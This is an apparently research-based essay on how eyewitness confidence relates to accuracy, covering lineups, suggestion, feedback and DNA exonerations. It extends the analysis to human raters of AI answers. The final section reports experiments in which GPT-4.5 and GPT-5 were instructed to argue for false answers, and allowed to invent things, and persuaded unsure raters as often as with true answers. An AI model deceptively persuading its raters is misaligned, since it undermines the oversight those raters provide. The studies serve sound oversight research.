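The second term grows as d′ shrinks, so a witness with a poor memory of the culprit needs a much stronger match. The table gives the result for a test with a single face.

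| d′ | Match she requires | Guilty suspects who pass | Innocent suspects who pass | Accuracy when she is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 70% | 0.7% | 99% |
| 2 | 2.47 | 32% | 0.7% | 98% |
| 1 | 3.44 | 0.7% | 0.03% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 6.14 | about 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 2 billion | 95% |

Certain identifications remain at least 95 percent accurate as d′ falls, because a witness is certain only when the odds that she is right are at least 19 to 1. But the share of witnesses who are certain falls sharply, from about a third of those who see the culprit when d′ is 2 to fewer than one in a hundred when d′ is 1.

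Without the adjustment, a witness who kept using 2.47 as her standard, however good or poor her view had been, would be right 91 percent of the time at a d′ of 1 and 78 percent at a d′ of 0.5.

Ayala's experiment tests this well, because people saw the culprit at one of five simulated distances, from 10 to 210 feet. The share of participants who identified a suspect with high confidence fell from 33 percent at 10 feet (more than 400 identifications) to fewer than 3 percent at 210 feet (33 identifications). These identifications were very accurate at most distances, but accuracy fell to 89 percent at 210 feet. Wixted and Mickes also estimated the criteria people were using and found that they spread further apart as the distance grew, as the theory predicts. People adjusted in the right direction, but not quite far enough at the longest distance.

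Confidence can indicate accuracy only if witnesses know roughly how good their memory is. They seem to know this better when they are looking at the lineup than beforehand. *Postdictive confidence (but not predictive confidence) predicts eyewitness memory accuracy* compares confidence stated at the test with confidence stated in advance, and only the first is a good guide to accuracy. Witnesses can still misjudge their memory. Brewer and colleagues found in 2021 that answering easy or difficult questions before a lineup changed what witnesses believed about their memory without changing how well they could tell the culprit from anyone else.

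The theory could apply to AI raters only if they have the same sort of self-knowledge. A rater who knows no pharmacology would have to realise how little she can tell about a drug interaction, and demand much better evidence than a pharmacist would before calling herself certain. The eyewitness data don't show that people can do this beyond memory judgments.

### Where the prediction fails

If a witness's view is bad enough, confidence stops being a good guide to accuracy. Even Mickes and Wixted have written that this must happen at some point, but researchers disagree about how bad the view has to be.

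Lockamyeir and colleagues tested 3,762 people at three simulated distances. At 3 metres, d′ was 1.58 and confident identifications of a suspect were about 97 percent accurate. At 20 metres, d′ was only 0.29 and the accuracy of confident identifications fell to 63 percent. Wixted and Mickes reply that the 63 percent estimate comes from only 19 identifications among 1,194 people, so a few participants who were not taking the task seriously could have lowered it.

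The reply is weaker than it looks. If 63 percent of the 19 identifications were correct, the other 7 were estimated identifications of innocent suspects. Researchers estimate that number by dividing all choices from target-absent lineups by six, so roughly 40 people must have picked someone from such a lineup with high confidence, compared with roughly 20 at 3 metres. These numbers are rough because Wixted and Mickes read some of the data off published graphs. But according to the theory, confident errors should nearly vanish when memory is this poor, and here they seem to have doubled.

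Giacona, Lampinen and Anastasi raised a similar worry about the Houston data. They sorted the cases by how many things were wrong with the witness's view. Among confident witnesses who picked anyone, 87 percent of those with a good view picked the suspect, compared with 71 percent of those with a poor one. Wixted and Mickes point out that most of the extra errors fell on fillers, whom nobody prosecutes. They found groups in Ayala's data with almost the same percentages, 88 and 73, and calculated that 98 and 96 percent, respectively, of the suspects picked in those groups were guilty.

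That is a good answer for a court, but it is less reassuring for anyone deciding how far to trust the witness herself, since confident witnesses with a poor view picked a known innocent more than twice as often as those with a better view. AI raters have no fillers to draw some of their mistaken picks, so the fall from 87 to 71 is probably the better warning for them.

The most direct recent challenge comes from Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025), in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*. Through virtual reality headsets, 1,055 people, most of them children, watched two men steal a woman's bags in a park. The thieves' faces were visible for either 6 or 34 seconds. Each person then saw a lineup for each thief, but only one of the two lineups contained the culprit. Memory was poor even after the long view, with d′ between 0.14 and 0.66 depending on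 the group.

Children who said they were "very sure" and picked a suspect were right about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Those aged 9 to 13 did better, at about 70 percent. Adults picked someone and said they were very sure in only 8 of 426 lineups, and all 8 picks were fillers. Adults who were "sure" were right about 73 percent of the time, calculated from the study's counts.

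Moore and colleagues conclude that confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy for either adults or children. The evidence against the theory is much stronger for the children. When d′ is about 0.5, a witness who demands 19-to-1 odds should almost never be certain, and the adults rarely were. Children aged 5 to 8 chose "very sure" in about a third of their lineups, even though they could barely tell the culprit from anyone else. Winsor and colleagues had found that when children got a better view, those who were confident were right 87 percent of the time at ages 4 to 6, 91 percent at ages 7 to 9 and 97 percent at ages 10 to 17. Young children may not yet recognize when their memories are unreliable.

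It is unclear how much of this applies to real crimes. The headset's picture may have been blurry, and people had to remember two thieves at once. But many real crimes also involve several people and plenty of distraction, which researchers usually leave out of their videos. If real memories are often as weak as these, confident identifications will be rare, and the few that occur may be less than 97 percent accurate.

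### Not every confident witness is equally reliable

A CAC shows the average accuracy of everyone who stated the same confidence. It would show 97 percent if each confident witness had a 3 percent chance of being wrong, and also if nine in ten were always right and the tenth was right only 70 percent of the time.

There is some evidence that witnesses differ in this way. Moore and colleagues list several groups for whom earlier studies found accuracy below 95 percent at high confidence. In a 2019 study by Grabman and colleagues, these groups included people who are poor at recognising faces, people who took a long time to decide, and people who explained their choice by saying that the face was familiar. Colloff and colleagues found lower accuracy among adults over 30, which is worrying because most studies have tested young adults.

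A poor face recogniser may not know that she is one, and if she thinks her ability is normal, she can't raise her standards to match it, as the theory requires. People may also use the confidence scale differently. Travis Seale-Carlisle, a psychologist at the University of Aberdeen, is developing software that estimates accuracy from the words witnesses use, partly because legal professionals worry that one person may say "80 percent" when as sure as they ever get, and another when seriously doubtful. So the speed of a decision and the witness's reasons are worth recording alongside the number. Wixted and Mickes agree, and warn against reading their results as "confidence trumps all".

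### What experts now agree on

Seale-Carlisle also led a survey of 76 scientists who study eyewitness memory, the first of its kind in more than 20 years. Earlier experts had agreed that confidence is only weakly related to accuracy. *New insights on expert opinion about eyewitness memory research* (Seale-Carlisle, Quigley-McBride and colleagues, 2024) found that experts now see potential value in initial confidence from a properly run lineup. According to BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted*, 90 percent agreed with a statement to that effect.

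However, the statement said only that if police follow best practices and ask about confidence immediately, a witness's confidence "can provide information about the eyewitness's accuracy". Experts could agree with that whether they think confident witnesses are right 75 percent of the time or 97 percent. The survey is good evidence that few experts still regard immediate confidence as useless, but it does not show how far to trust it.

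Some of the people who have argued most about this have come closer to agreeing. In *Eyewitness suspect identification*, Lindsay, Wixted and colleagues agree that the old view, that confident identifications are only slightly more accurate than hesitant ones, should be replaced by a more nuanced one. Its six authors include Ryan Fitzgerald, who has questioned whether the Houston lineups were fair. *Reasons to Doubt the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory* (2018) accepts that experts have understated witnesses' reliability, and warns that overstating it is a comparable risk. Elizabeth Loftus, whose experiments since the 1970s did most to show how easily memories change, still thinks Wixted overstates their accuracy.

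According to BBC Science Focus, critics mainly question how often real witnesses meet the conditions. Laboratory volunteers go straight from the video to the lineup without talking to anyone. Real witnesses may wait days, discuss the crime with other witnesses, answer leading questions from the police or look for the culprit online before their first lineup, and nobody knows how many do.

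## How does suggestion break the link between confidence and accuracy?

A witness's confidence is a good guide to accuracy as long as it comes from her memory of the crime. Psychologists have exposed volunteers to misleading news reports, badly designed lineups and praise, and all of these can leave witnesses confident and wrong. When something other than memory makes a witness surer, she usually can't tell how much of her certainty came from it.

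### Before the lineup

In one of Elizabeth Loftus's best-known experiments, volunteers saw slides of a car stopping at a stop sign. According to BBC Science Focus, some then heard an account of the scene that mentioned a yield sign, and they were more likely to remember one afterwards. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. They still disagree about whether the false detail replaces the original memory or both survive and the witness mixes up which one she saw.

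Faces can get into memory in the same way. In 1984 the serial killer Ted Bundy argued on appeal that a witness had picked him out only because she had seen his picture in a newspaper. The prosecution answered that the newspaper had shown him from the front, whereas she had seen the culprit in profile, and the court dismissed the appeal. Deering, Colloff and colleagues (2024) tested the prosecution's argument in *Does presenting perpetrator and innocent suspect faces from different facial angles influence…*. They showed 2,051 people a 17-second video of a man stealing a handbag, with his face visible either from the front or in profile. A minute later, everyone watched a news report that showed, for seven seconds, a photograph of an innocent local man whom police had arrested because he looked like the thief on CCTV. After another minute, they saw a lineup containing either the thief or the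 innocent man.

People who picked a suspect with 80 to 100 percent confidence were right only about 70 percent of the time. Deering and colleagues report that accuracy was around 80 percent for those who had seen the thief from the front and 55 percent for those who had seen him in profile, though their published counts give somewhat higher figures of 89 and 58 percent. The angle of the news photograph made little difference, which gives little support to the prosecution's argument.

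Everyone in the experiment saw the news report, so we can't tell how many of these errors it caused. The researchers had also chosen the filler who most resembled the thief to be the innocent man. But the choices suggest that the report mattered. Among people who saw profile views and a lineup without the thief, 249 picked the man from the news and 15 picked one of the five fillers. An earlier check with people who had not seen the crime found the lineups fair, so resemblance alone probably can't explain such a large difference.

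An officer can also mislead a witness about the lineup itself. Wixted and Wells imagine one who phones her, says "We got the guy" and asks her to come and pick him out. In 2012 Quinlivan and colleagues found that leading witnesses to expect the culprit in the lineup largely cancelled the effect of the usual warning that he might not be there. When the culprit was absent, these witnesses made more mistaken identifications and were more confident in them.

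The five rules for a pristine lineup do not cover that phone call, because they take effect only when the official procedure starts. Wixted and Wells know of no workable way to prevent it. They also think the problem could grow as more people learn how informative a witness's initial confidence is. This seems right, because a detective who knows that a confident first choice will decide the case has more reason to prepare the witness for it.

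### During the lineup

A lineup can suggest who the suspect is even if no one says so. The National Academies guide describes the case of Uriah Courtney, whom two people identified as the attacker of a 16-year-old student. They had described a brown-haired white man of about 25 with a goatee. Three of the five fillers had no beard or moustache, and Courtney's goatee stood out the most. The officer who ran the lineups knew which man was the suspect. Even so, the victim said only that Courtney's photograph was "most similar", that she was "not sure" and that she was 60 percent confident. At the trial she said she was sure and would never forget what he looked like. Courtney received a life sentence and served eight years before DNA from her clothing excluded him.

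When the suspect stands out in a lineup, he draws mistaken choices that would otherwise have gone to the fillers. Wixted and Wells replotted the results of several experiments with unfair lineups as confidence-accuracy characteristic (CAC) curves. In all of them, the most confident witnesses were less accurate than the 97 percent usually found with fair lineups.

Wetmore and colleagues compared fair and biased lineups in 2015. Among witnesses who gave the top confidence rating, 7, suspect identifications were 100 percent accurate with fair lineups and 80 percent accurate with biased ones. At a rating of 6, accuracy was 96 percent with fair lineups and 75 percent with biased ones. Colloff, Wade and Strange showed people a culprit with a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. When everyone in the lineup had the feature, or the researchers had covered it up on everyone, confident identifications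 were right about 86 percent of the time, compared with about 66 percent when only the suspect had it.

In 2012, Mickes, Flowe and Wixted went furthest in making the innocent suspect resemble the culprit. They altered the hair colour, skin tone, nose and face shape in the culprit's own photograph to create the suspect's. Confident identifications were about 70 percent accurate. Such a close resemblance can also occur in real cases, as when Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault by a man who looked strikingly like him. The police had found McAlister through a sketch that the victim helped to make.

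Wixted and Wells argue that when an innocent suspect resembles the culprit, it is rarely a coincidence. If police look for someone who matches a sketch or a still from a security camera, they will find someone who looks like the culprit, whether or not that person is guilty. Wixted and Wells could find no DNA exoneration that chance resemblance alone explained.

Adding more faces to a lineup does not always help. Charman, Wells and Joy found in 2011 that fillers who look nothing like the culprit can make witnesses more confident when they choose an innocent person who does resemble him. Wixted and Wells call this the dud effect. The extreme case is a showup, in which officers present a single person to the witness soon after the crime. A mistaken witness has no filler to choose, and she may infer from the procedure that the police think they have the right man.

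The person running the lineup can also affect how sure the witness feels. In 2001 Garrioch and Brimacombe randomly assigned volunteers to be witnesses or lineup administrators. They led some administrators to believe that the culprit was in a particular position and told the others nothing, though the culprit was never in the lineup. They gave all the administrators a script and told them to stick to it. Witnesses who picked the face their administrator expected reported much more confidence than witnesses whose administrator had no expectation.

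Videotapes showed that the lineup administrators with expectations behaved differently after the choice, in their gestures and tone of voice. Yet all the administrators believed they had given no feedback, and 95 percent of the witnesses believed they had received none. Asking them whether anything improper happened would therefore have been a useless check.

### After the lineup

In 1998 Wells and Bradfield told witnesses who had made a mistaken identification, "Good, you identified the suspect", and their confidence rose at once. Many experiments have since repeated this. Steblay, Wells and Douglass pooled the results in 2014 and found that such comments raised confidence in mistaken identifications by about one standard deviation. Confidence in correct identifications rises less, so praise narrows the gap in confidence between witnesses who are right and those who are wrong.

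An example with invented numbers shows what an increase of that size can do. Suppose half of the witnesses who pick someone from a lineup are right. Suppose also that confidence follows a normal curve in each group, with an average of 70 percent for the correct witnesses and 50 percent for the mistaken ones, and a standard deviation of 20 points for both. Then 16 percent of the correct witnesses and 2 percent of the mistaken ones state at least 90 percent confidence, and witnesses at that level are right 87 percent of the time. If a detective then praises every witness, and this raises confidence by 10 points among the correct and 20 points among the mistaken, those shares rise to 31 percent and 16 percent. Accuracy at that level drops to 66 percent, although no witness has changed their choice.

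Most of these experiments ask witnesses how confident they *were* when they made the choice, before the praise, rather than how confident they are now. Praise still raises their answers, which means they misremember their earlier doubt. In 2000 Jennifer Thompson wrote in The New York Times that she had been "completely confident" when she picked out Ronald Cotton's photograph. If no one recorded a witness's confidence at the time, a court cannot recover it by asking the witness to think back.

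Feedback also changes what witnesses say about how good their view was and how much attention they paid. If a juror checks a witness's confidence against her account of her view, the feedback may have inflated both. When Wells and Bradfield asked witnesses whether the feedback had influenced them, most said no, but it had affected them as much as it had affected those who said yes.

Like praise, hearing that somebody else has identified the same person makes witnesses more confident in their choice, and so does preparing for cross-examination. Wixted and Wells suggest that rehearsing an event makes the memory more vivid and easier to recall, so it feels truer even if it is false.

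A second lineup is harmful even if the police run it perfectly. The Association for Psychological Science's *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* summarises an explanation by Wixted, Wells, Loftus and the law professor Brandon Garrett. At the first lineup, a witness closely compares each face with the one she remembers from the crime, which leaves her with a good memory of every face in the lineup, including the suspect's. At the second lineup, the suspect feels familiar even if he is innocent, and she may attribute this to the crime instead of the first lineup.

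The four also describe the case of Charles Don Flores. A Texas court sentenced him to death for murder, mainly on the evidence of an eyewitness who confidently identified him at trial. She had not identified him in the first lineup, and her original description of the culprit did not match him. They argue that her evidence, properly understood, favours his innocence.

Loftus and Wixted coauthored a paper even though they disagree a lot about how reliable memory is. They agree that a witness's later confidence is nearly worthless and that a memory can be tested only once without contamination. In UC San Diego's *How Eyewitness Memory Can Serve Justice*, Wixted compares memory with DNA and fingerprints, which investigators hurry to collect before anything contaminates them.

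### How much harm can a small push do?

Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. The witness from the likelihood-ratio account has a d′ of 2 and says "certain" only when a face matches her memory with a strength of at least 2.47. In a test with a single face, where half of the suspects are guilty, 98 percent of her certain identifications are correct.

Now suppose that something other than her memory of the crime adds to the match. Let $g$ be the amount it adds for guilty suspects and $i$ the amount it adds for innocent ones, both in standard deviations. Then

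$$\text{accuracy when certain} = \frac{\Phi(d' + g - 2.47)}{\Phi(d' + g - 2.47) + \Phi(i - 2.47)}$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal curve that lies below $x$. The table shows what a push of one unit does. Its last column repeats the calculation with the 35 percent base rate that Wixted and his colleagues estimated for Houston.

| Push | Certain about a guilty suspect | Certain about an innocent suspect | Accuracy, 50% guilty | Accuracy, 35% guilty |
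|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 0.7% | 98% | 96% |
| One unit for every suspect | 70% | 7.1% | 91% | 84% |
| One unit for innocent suspects only | 32% | 7.1% | 82% | 71% |

When the push applies to every suspect, guilty and innocent faces move up together, so d′ is still 2 and measuring discriminability alone would not reveal the problem. But the push has the same effect as lowering the witness's standard for "certain" from 2.47 to 1.47. In 1,000 lineups, half of them with a guilty suspect, confident identifications of guilty men would rise from about 160 to 351, and those of innocent men from about 3 to 35. A police chief would see more than twice as many confident identifications and might think the new procedure was an improvement.

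An officer who leans towards the suspect gives this sort of push, since he does not know whether the suspect is guilty, and so does a lineup in which only the suspect has a black eye. By contrast, a news photograph of the wrong man, or a sketch that leads police to a lookalike, strengthens the match for an innocent man but not for the real culprit. The two averages are then only one unit apart, so d′ falls to 1 as well.

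The witness could correct for a push if she knew about it. If every suspect felt one unit more familiar than he should, she could raise her standard to 3.47, and her certain identifications would be 98 percent accurate again. The likelihood-ratio account assumes that people adjust this way for a bad view, and evidence suggests that adults roughly do. Suggestion is different because people don't notice it, as the witnesses who denied any influence show.

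The model also implies that suggestion reduces the accuracy of confident witnesses more when their memories are weaker. A witness with a d′ of 1 has to set her threshold for saying "certain" at a match of 3.44 to be right 96 percent of the time without suggestion. If suggestion raises the match of innocent suspects by one unit, that falls to 50 percent, because they now match her memory as well as the culprit does. The results from Deering and colleagues fit this, since confident accuracy was not far above chance among people who had seen the thief only in profile. However, a poor view can also weaken the link between confidence and accuracy on its own, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

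The model leaves out fillers, whom some mistaken witnesses would choose in a real lineup, and nobody knows how many units of push a newspaper photograph or a phone call adds. In the experiments with unfair lineups, accuracy at high confidence ranged from 66 to 88 percent. When half of the suspects are guilty and d′ is 2, the model predicts 82 percent if only innocent suspects get the push, which is within that range, and 91 percent if every suspect does, which is just above it.

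### What do the wrongful convictions show?

Researchers have used DNA exonerations to study contamination in real cases, and have reached opposite conclusions from the same files. For a 2011 book, Garrett reviewed the first 250 DNA exonerations in the United States. Mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to 190 of the convictions, and he obtained the trial records for 161 of those. In nearly all of these trials, the eyewitnesses were highly confident in court.

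The records showed that in 64 cases witnesses had at first picked a filler, another suspect or nobody. In 34 cases they testified that they had been unsure when they first identified the defendant, and in 15 they said that they never saw the culprit's face. At least one of these problems appeared in 91 of the 161 cases, or 57 percent. Garrett also found evidence of suggestive or encouraging remarks by the police in 125 cases, according to BuzzFeed News' *Study Of Houston Robberies Finds That Eyewitnesses Are Surprisingly Reliable*.

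Wixted concluded that the witnesses' memories gave the right signal at the start and that the legal system ignored it. He and two colleagues wrote in 2018 that no witness in such cases was "both mistaken and highly confident" on the first test. He testified in a New York criminal trial in 2019 that the witnesses in all 91 cases had made clear they were not confident.

Berkowitz and colleagues, who include both Garrett and Loftus, object that the records cannot support this. Only 34 witnesses mentioned having been unsure, and they did so at trial, months or years later. Police recorded the whole identification procedure in only 4 of the 161 cases, and lawyers did not always ask witnesses how sure they had been at the start. For the other 70 cases, nobody knows whether the witness was hesitant or completely confident at first.

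The critics are right about the 70 cases, and "none" was too strong. The other 91 support Wixted more than the critics allow, because a witness who picked nobody from a lineup, or picked a filler, was plainly not confident that the defendant was the culprit. But a witness who picked a filler may have been quite sure of that choice, which would be a confident error even though it could not convict anybody.

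The gaps in the records could hide doubts as well as confidence. Praise makes people remember having been surer than they were, so some witnesses who told the court they had been certain from the start had probably hesitated. Police files also leave out some warning signs. In an experiment by Rodriguez and Berry, people running a lineup who knew which face was the suspect's often failed to record choices of fillers, while those who didn't know recorded everything. Studies of real police files have found the same gap.

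The harder objection for Wixted is that a witness's memory may already have been tested before the first lineup. Berkowitz and colleagues looked at 703 exonerations in the National Registry of Exonerations that involved mistaken eyewitnesses. In 321 of them (46 percent), police had come to suspect the innocent person because of an eyewitness's memory. Sometimes the witness had described someone like him, or knew his face from somewhere else, such as the grocery store. Sometimes a victim drove past a man in the street and told the police that he was her attacker. If police then put that man in a lineup, her choice mostly shows that she recognises the man she saw from the car. A good lineup and a prompt record of her confidence cannot undo that contamination. *Reasons to Doubt the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory* raises the same problem for police interviews.

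Wixted and others replied in *Doing right by the eyewitness evidence* (2022), and Garrett, Berkowitz and Loftus answered them in *Eyewitness Confidence May Not Be Ready for the Courts* (2022). In 2025 Wixted published an analysis of a much larger set of cases. It covered more than 900 exonerations in which an eyewitness had misidentified someone in court, according to BBC Science Focus. That is probably most of the known American cases, since *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context* reports that the National Registry listed 995 involving mistaken identification in May 2025.

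Wixted's team found reports of the first test for 208 of the cases. In 190, the witness had said that the culprit wasn't there, chosen a filler or identified the suspect only hesitantly. In the other 18, or about 9 percent, the witness had confidently identified an innocent person. Confident errors on the first test do happen, contrary to the claim from 2018, but they are a small minority of the cases with a report of that test.

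This is good evidence that a witness's doubt at the first test is a warning, which Berkowitz and colleagues already accepted. It is much weaker evidence that confidence at the first test can be trusted. About 700 of the cases have no information about the first test. More importantly, a jury needs to know how often confident witnesses are mistaken, and exonerations can't show that because they include only the mistaken ones. Researchers would also have to count the confident witnesses who were right, and no database records how many arrests or trials depend on eyewitnesses.

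Confident errors could also be rare in the files because few witnesses, right or wrong, were confident. Wixted and Mickes make this point themselves in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*. Ayala's experiment showed that a poor view makes high confidence rare. If many witnesses in the exoneration cases saw the culprit in the dark or for a few seconds, we should expect few confident errors, even if confident witnesses in such conditions are not especially accurate.

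Wixted has counted five cases in which a weak first test helped to overturn a conviction. A prisoner whom a witness confidently identified from the start can't make that argument, so he may be less likely to appear in the files. Five cases are too few to change the overall picture much, though the number will probably grow if courts follow Wixted's advice.

A court can weigh the early records in a prisoner's case without deciding whether a confident witness is right 80 or 97 percent of the time. Mickes, Wilson and Wixted (2025) argue in *The cognitive science of eyewitness memory* that the first test often points towards the innocence of the person convicted. Flores's case is an example.

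### What is confidence worth after a flawed procedure?

In *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*, Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) warn against concluding that one broken rule makes a witness's confidence meaningless. Wixted and Wells showed that confidence is a good guide *if* the procedure is pristine, and readers may wrongly take them to mean *only if*. Mickes and colleagues note that confidence and accuracy remain strongly related in the experiments with unfair lineups. Accuracy is lower at every level of confidence, but confident witnesses are still more accurate than hesitant ones.

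They also doubt that all five rules matter equally. In an experiment, Mickes and others warned only some people that the culprit might not be in the lineup. Suspect identifications were 93 percent accurate both with and without the warning. Nobody in those groups rated their confidence, so the result is weak evidence about confident witnesses in particular. A review of similar experiments suggests that the warning makes people less willing to choose anyone but hardly changes how accurate their choices are.

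Quinlivan's results seem to contradict this, since witnesses who expected to find the culprit became more confident in their mistakes. Both findings can be true if leaving out the warning lowers only the standard for choosing somebody, while being told that the police have the culprit also lowers the standard for feeling certain. In the model above, confident witnesses become less accurate only when the standard for feeling certain drops.

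Studies also conflict on the effect of officers who know which person is the suspect. Garrioch and Brimacombe found that these officers' expectations raised witnesses' confidence in mistaken choices. But in a 2013 experiment by Clark and colleagues, people who were steered towards an innocent suspect were less confident than those who chose him unprompted, while steering made no difference to confidence in correct identifications. Steering therefore made confidence a better guide to accuracy in that experiment.

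Mickes and colleagues use these results to argue against telling jurors to consider confidence only when the police followed every rule. That instruction would direct jurors towards details of the procedure, and in their view the witness's confidence is a better guide to whether she is right. They add that the rules change. Showing the faces one at a time was a standard recommendation around 2011, but by 2017 the US Department of Justice was suggesting that it may be less accurate than showing them together.

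Their argument works for ranking witnesses but not for taking a confidence statement at face value. A juror should trust a confident witness from one of Colloff's unfair lineups more than a hesitant one from the same lineups. But if he has heard that confident witnesses are right about 97 percent of the time, he will expect one error in 33 when the actual rate is one in three. He can't know how much to discount the witness's confidence unless someone has measured accuracy under the same flawed conditions.

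The timing of the influence may explain why Clark's result differs from Garrioch and Brimacombe's. A witness who lets an officer steer her into choosing somebody may know that she is going along with him, and so state low confidence. The people in Garrioch and Brimacombe's experiment had already chosen when the other person's manner changed, so the reaction looked like confirmation. If so, an officer who asks about confidence before anyone reacts to the choice will still hear the steered witness's doubt, but one who asks after a reaction may not.

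## What happens to raters' confidence after they read AI-written arguments?

The timing of a confidence rating may matter as much for AI raters as for witnesses. A rater who reads an argument for an answer before judging it has heard one side before she reports her confidence. Since 2024, several research teams have measured people's confidence before and after an AI system advised or argued with them. No published study appears to plot accuracy at each level of confidence both with and without a suggestive argument, so most of the evidence concerns averages.

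### How good is confidence before anyone argues?

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people without forensic training to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Each person saw 20 images like those submitted in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. Half were real, and people rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 (guessing) to 7 (completely certain). They were right 64.8 percent of the time. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent at a rating of 2 to 82 percent at a rating of 7, so confidence was a useful guide to which judgements to trust.

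It was also too high. To compare ratings with accuracy, the researchers turned each rating $c$ into a probability of being right:

$$p = 0.5 + \frac{c-1}{12}$$

If a confidence rating of 1 is converted to 50 percent and a 7 to 100 percent, the average rating of 5.18 becomes 85 percent, which is 20 points above the actual accuracy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy across the scale was also 20 points, which suggests that nearly all of the miscalibration was overconfidence.

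The 82 percent is not comparable with the 97 percent for confident witnesses because the task had no fillers. Like witnesses, though, the raters were more accurate when they decided quickly. The fastest fifth of judgements took about 12 seconds and were right 72 percent of the time, while the slowest fifth took about two minutes and were right 61 percent of the time. Tan and colleagues also gave the images to four AI models, which were less accurate when they reported more confidence.

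On other tasks, people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right, even before anyone tries to persuade them. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and chose ones that people often get wrong. For example, if a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, on which day was it half as big as on day 10? The answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting. People gave 21 percent of their answers with at least 90 percent confidence, and 55 percent of those answers were right, compared with roughly half of all answers.

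A developer therefore can't assume that a confidence curve from one batch of questions applies to another. When wrong answers are tempting, a rater's confidence may be almost useless as a guide to accuracy, even without contamination.

### What a minute of persuasion did

Jones and colleagues used these questions to test how a suggestive argument affects confidence. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 percent. Each then discussed five of the questions by text message with GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI has since retired. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. They told the students to expect "an advisor" who might not always be correct. The conversations could last five minutes but averaged 1.2 minutes.

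The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all four, in two or in none, and students saw the correct answer after each conversation. For the fifth conversation, which was the test, the researchers picked either the student's least confident correct answer or her least confident wrong one, and the advisor argued against it.

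Average confidence on this last question rose from 21 to 76 percent, while accuracy went from 51 to 47 percent. The model persuaded students 79 percent of the time, about as often when its answer was false (82 percent) as when it was true (76 percent).

Part of the rise in confidence comes from the study's design. If someone rates 30 questions and a researcher picks one of those she was least sure about, she will probably rate it higher the next time, even if nothing has happened in between. This is called regression to the mean. No group rated the question a second time without a conversation, so we don't know how large this effect was. But it should not raise confidence much above the average for all the questions, which was about 65 percent, and students ended up at 76 percent. Regression could therefore account for at most about 44 of the 55 points, and probably accounts for far fewer,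 since people usually have good reasons for being unsure.

The design also kept accuracy near 50 percent for students who could not tell good arguments from bad ones. Students had already answered half of the test questions correctly, and on those the model argued for the wrong answer. On the other half, it argued for the right one. A student who always kept their first answer would have scored about 50 percent, as would one who always switched to the model's. The fall from 51 to 47 percent is therefore not evidence that AI advice makes people less accurate in ordinary use, where most of the advice may be right.

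The chance that a student who changes her mind is right depends on the base rate, as it does for a witness who picks a suspect. With the students' figures of 76 and 82 percent, Bayes's theorem implies that people who changed their minds would be right 48 percent of the time if the AI were right 50 percent of the time, and 89 percent of the time if it were right 90 percent of the time. In the second case, their agreement would add nothing, because the AI's answers would already be 90 percent accurate.

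To estimate how often people would switch answers by chance, Jones and colleagues assumed that someone with confidence $c$ would switch with probability $(1-c)/2$, so a person with no confidence would switch half the time and a fully confident person never would. If we read the students' final confidence in the same way, 76 percent confidence corresponds to an 88 percent chance of being right, but they were right 47 percent of the time.

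### Can people tell true arguments from false ones?

This question is about discriminability, or how well raters tell true answers from false ones. Measures from signal detection theory apply if we count accepting a true answer as a hit and accepting a false one as a false alarm.

The fourth experiment gives the best comparison. Jones and colleagues recruited adults online and tested them on questions they had been very confident about, rightly or wrongly. The advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant, and the researchers told the advisor which answer to argue for. The table's first two columns show the study's results on the final question, and d′ and the criterion are calculated from them.

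| Advisor, and people's confidence beforehand | Accepted a true answer | Accepted a false answer | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 21% confident (Experiment 1) | 76% | 82% | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| AI, 90% confident (Experiment 4) | 78% | 63% | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Another person, 90% confident (Experiment 4) | 65% | 33% | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The first d′ is slightly below zero, but the difference between 76 and 82 percent could be chance, so the unsure students had no detectable ability to tell true arguments from false ones. People who began confident had some ability to do so. They were also more willing to accept an answer from the AI than from another person, whether it was true or false. This is a lower criterion, like that of a witness who picks someone from a lineup because she assumes the culprit must be there.

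The contrast between AI and human advisors is less certain than the table suggests. True answers had a clear advantage with human advisors and only a borderline one with the AI (p = .06), but the difference between those two advantages was not statistically significant. Human advisors did worst when arguing for a false answer that they believed to be false, succeeding only 26 percent of the time, while the AI had no such difficulty. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human ones, and it used mathematics in 59 percent of its conversations, compared with 13 percent for people.

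The first and final conversations from all four experiments included 677 cases in which the AI disagreed with the person. Among people who had been 50 percent confident, the AI's estimated success rate was about 1 percentage point higher when it argued for a true answer than when it argued for a false one. Among those who had been 90 percent confident, the gap was about 17 points, mainly because confident people who were right were harder to persuade. The AI's estimated success rate with people who were right fell from 82 percent at 50 percent confidence to 60 percent at 90 percent confidence. For people who were wrong, it fell only from 83 to 77 percent.

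People seem to resist a false argument when they know something that contradicts it. This is a problem when raters judge answers outside their expertise, because a rater who starts out unsure knows little that could counter the argument. Prior knowledge also helps explain why confidence rose in the first experiment but fell from 90 to 78 percent in the fourth, while accuracy in the fourth rose from 50 to 61 percent. A suggestive argument can make people surer, but it can also make someone who is confidently wrong less sure.

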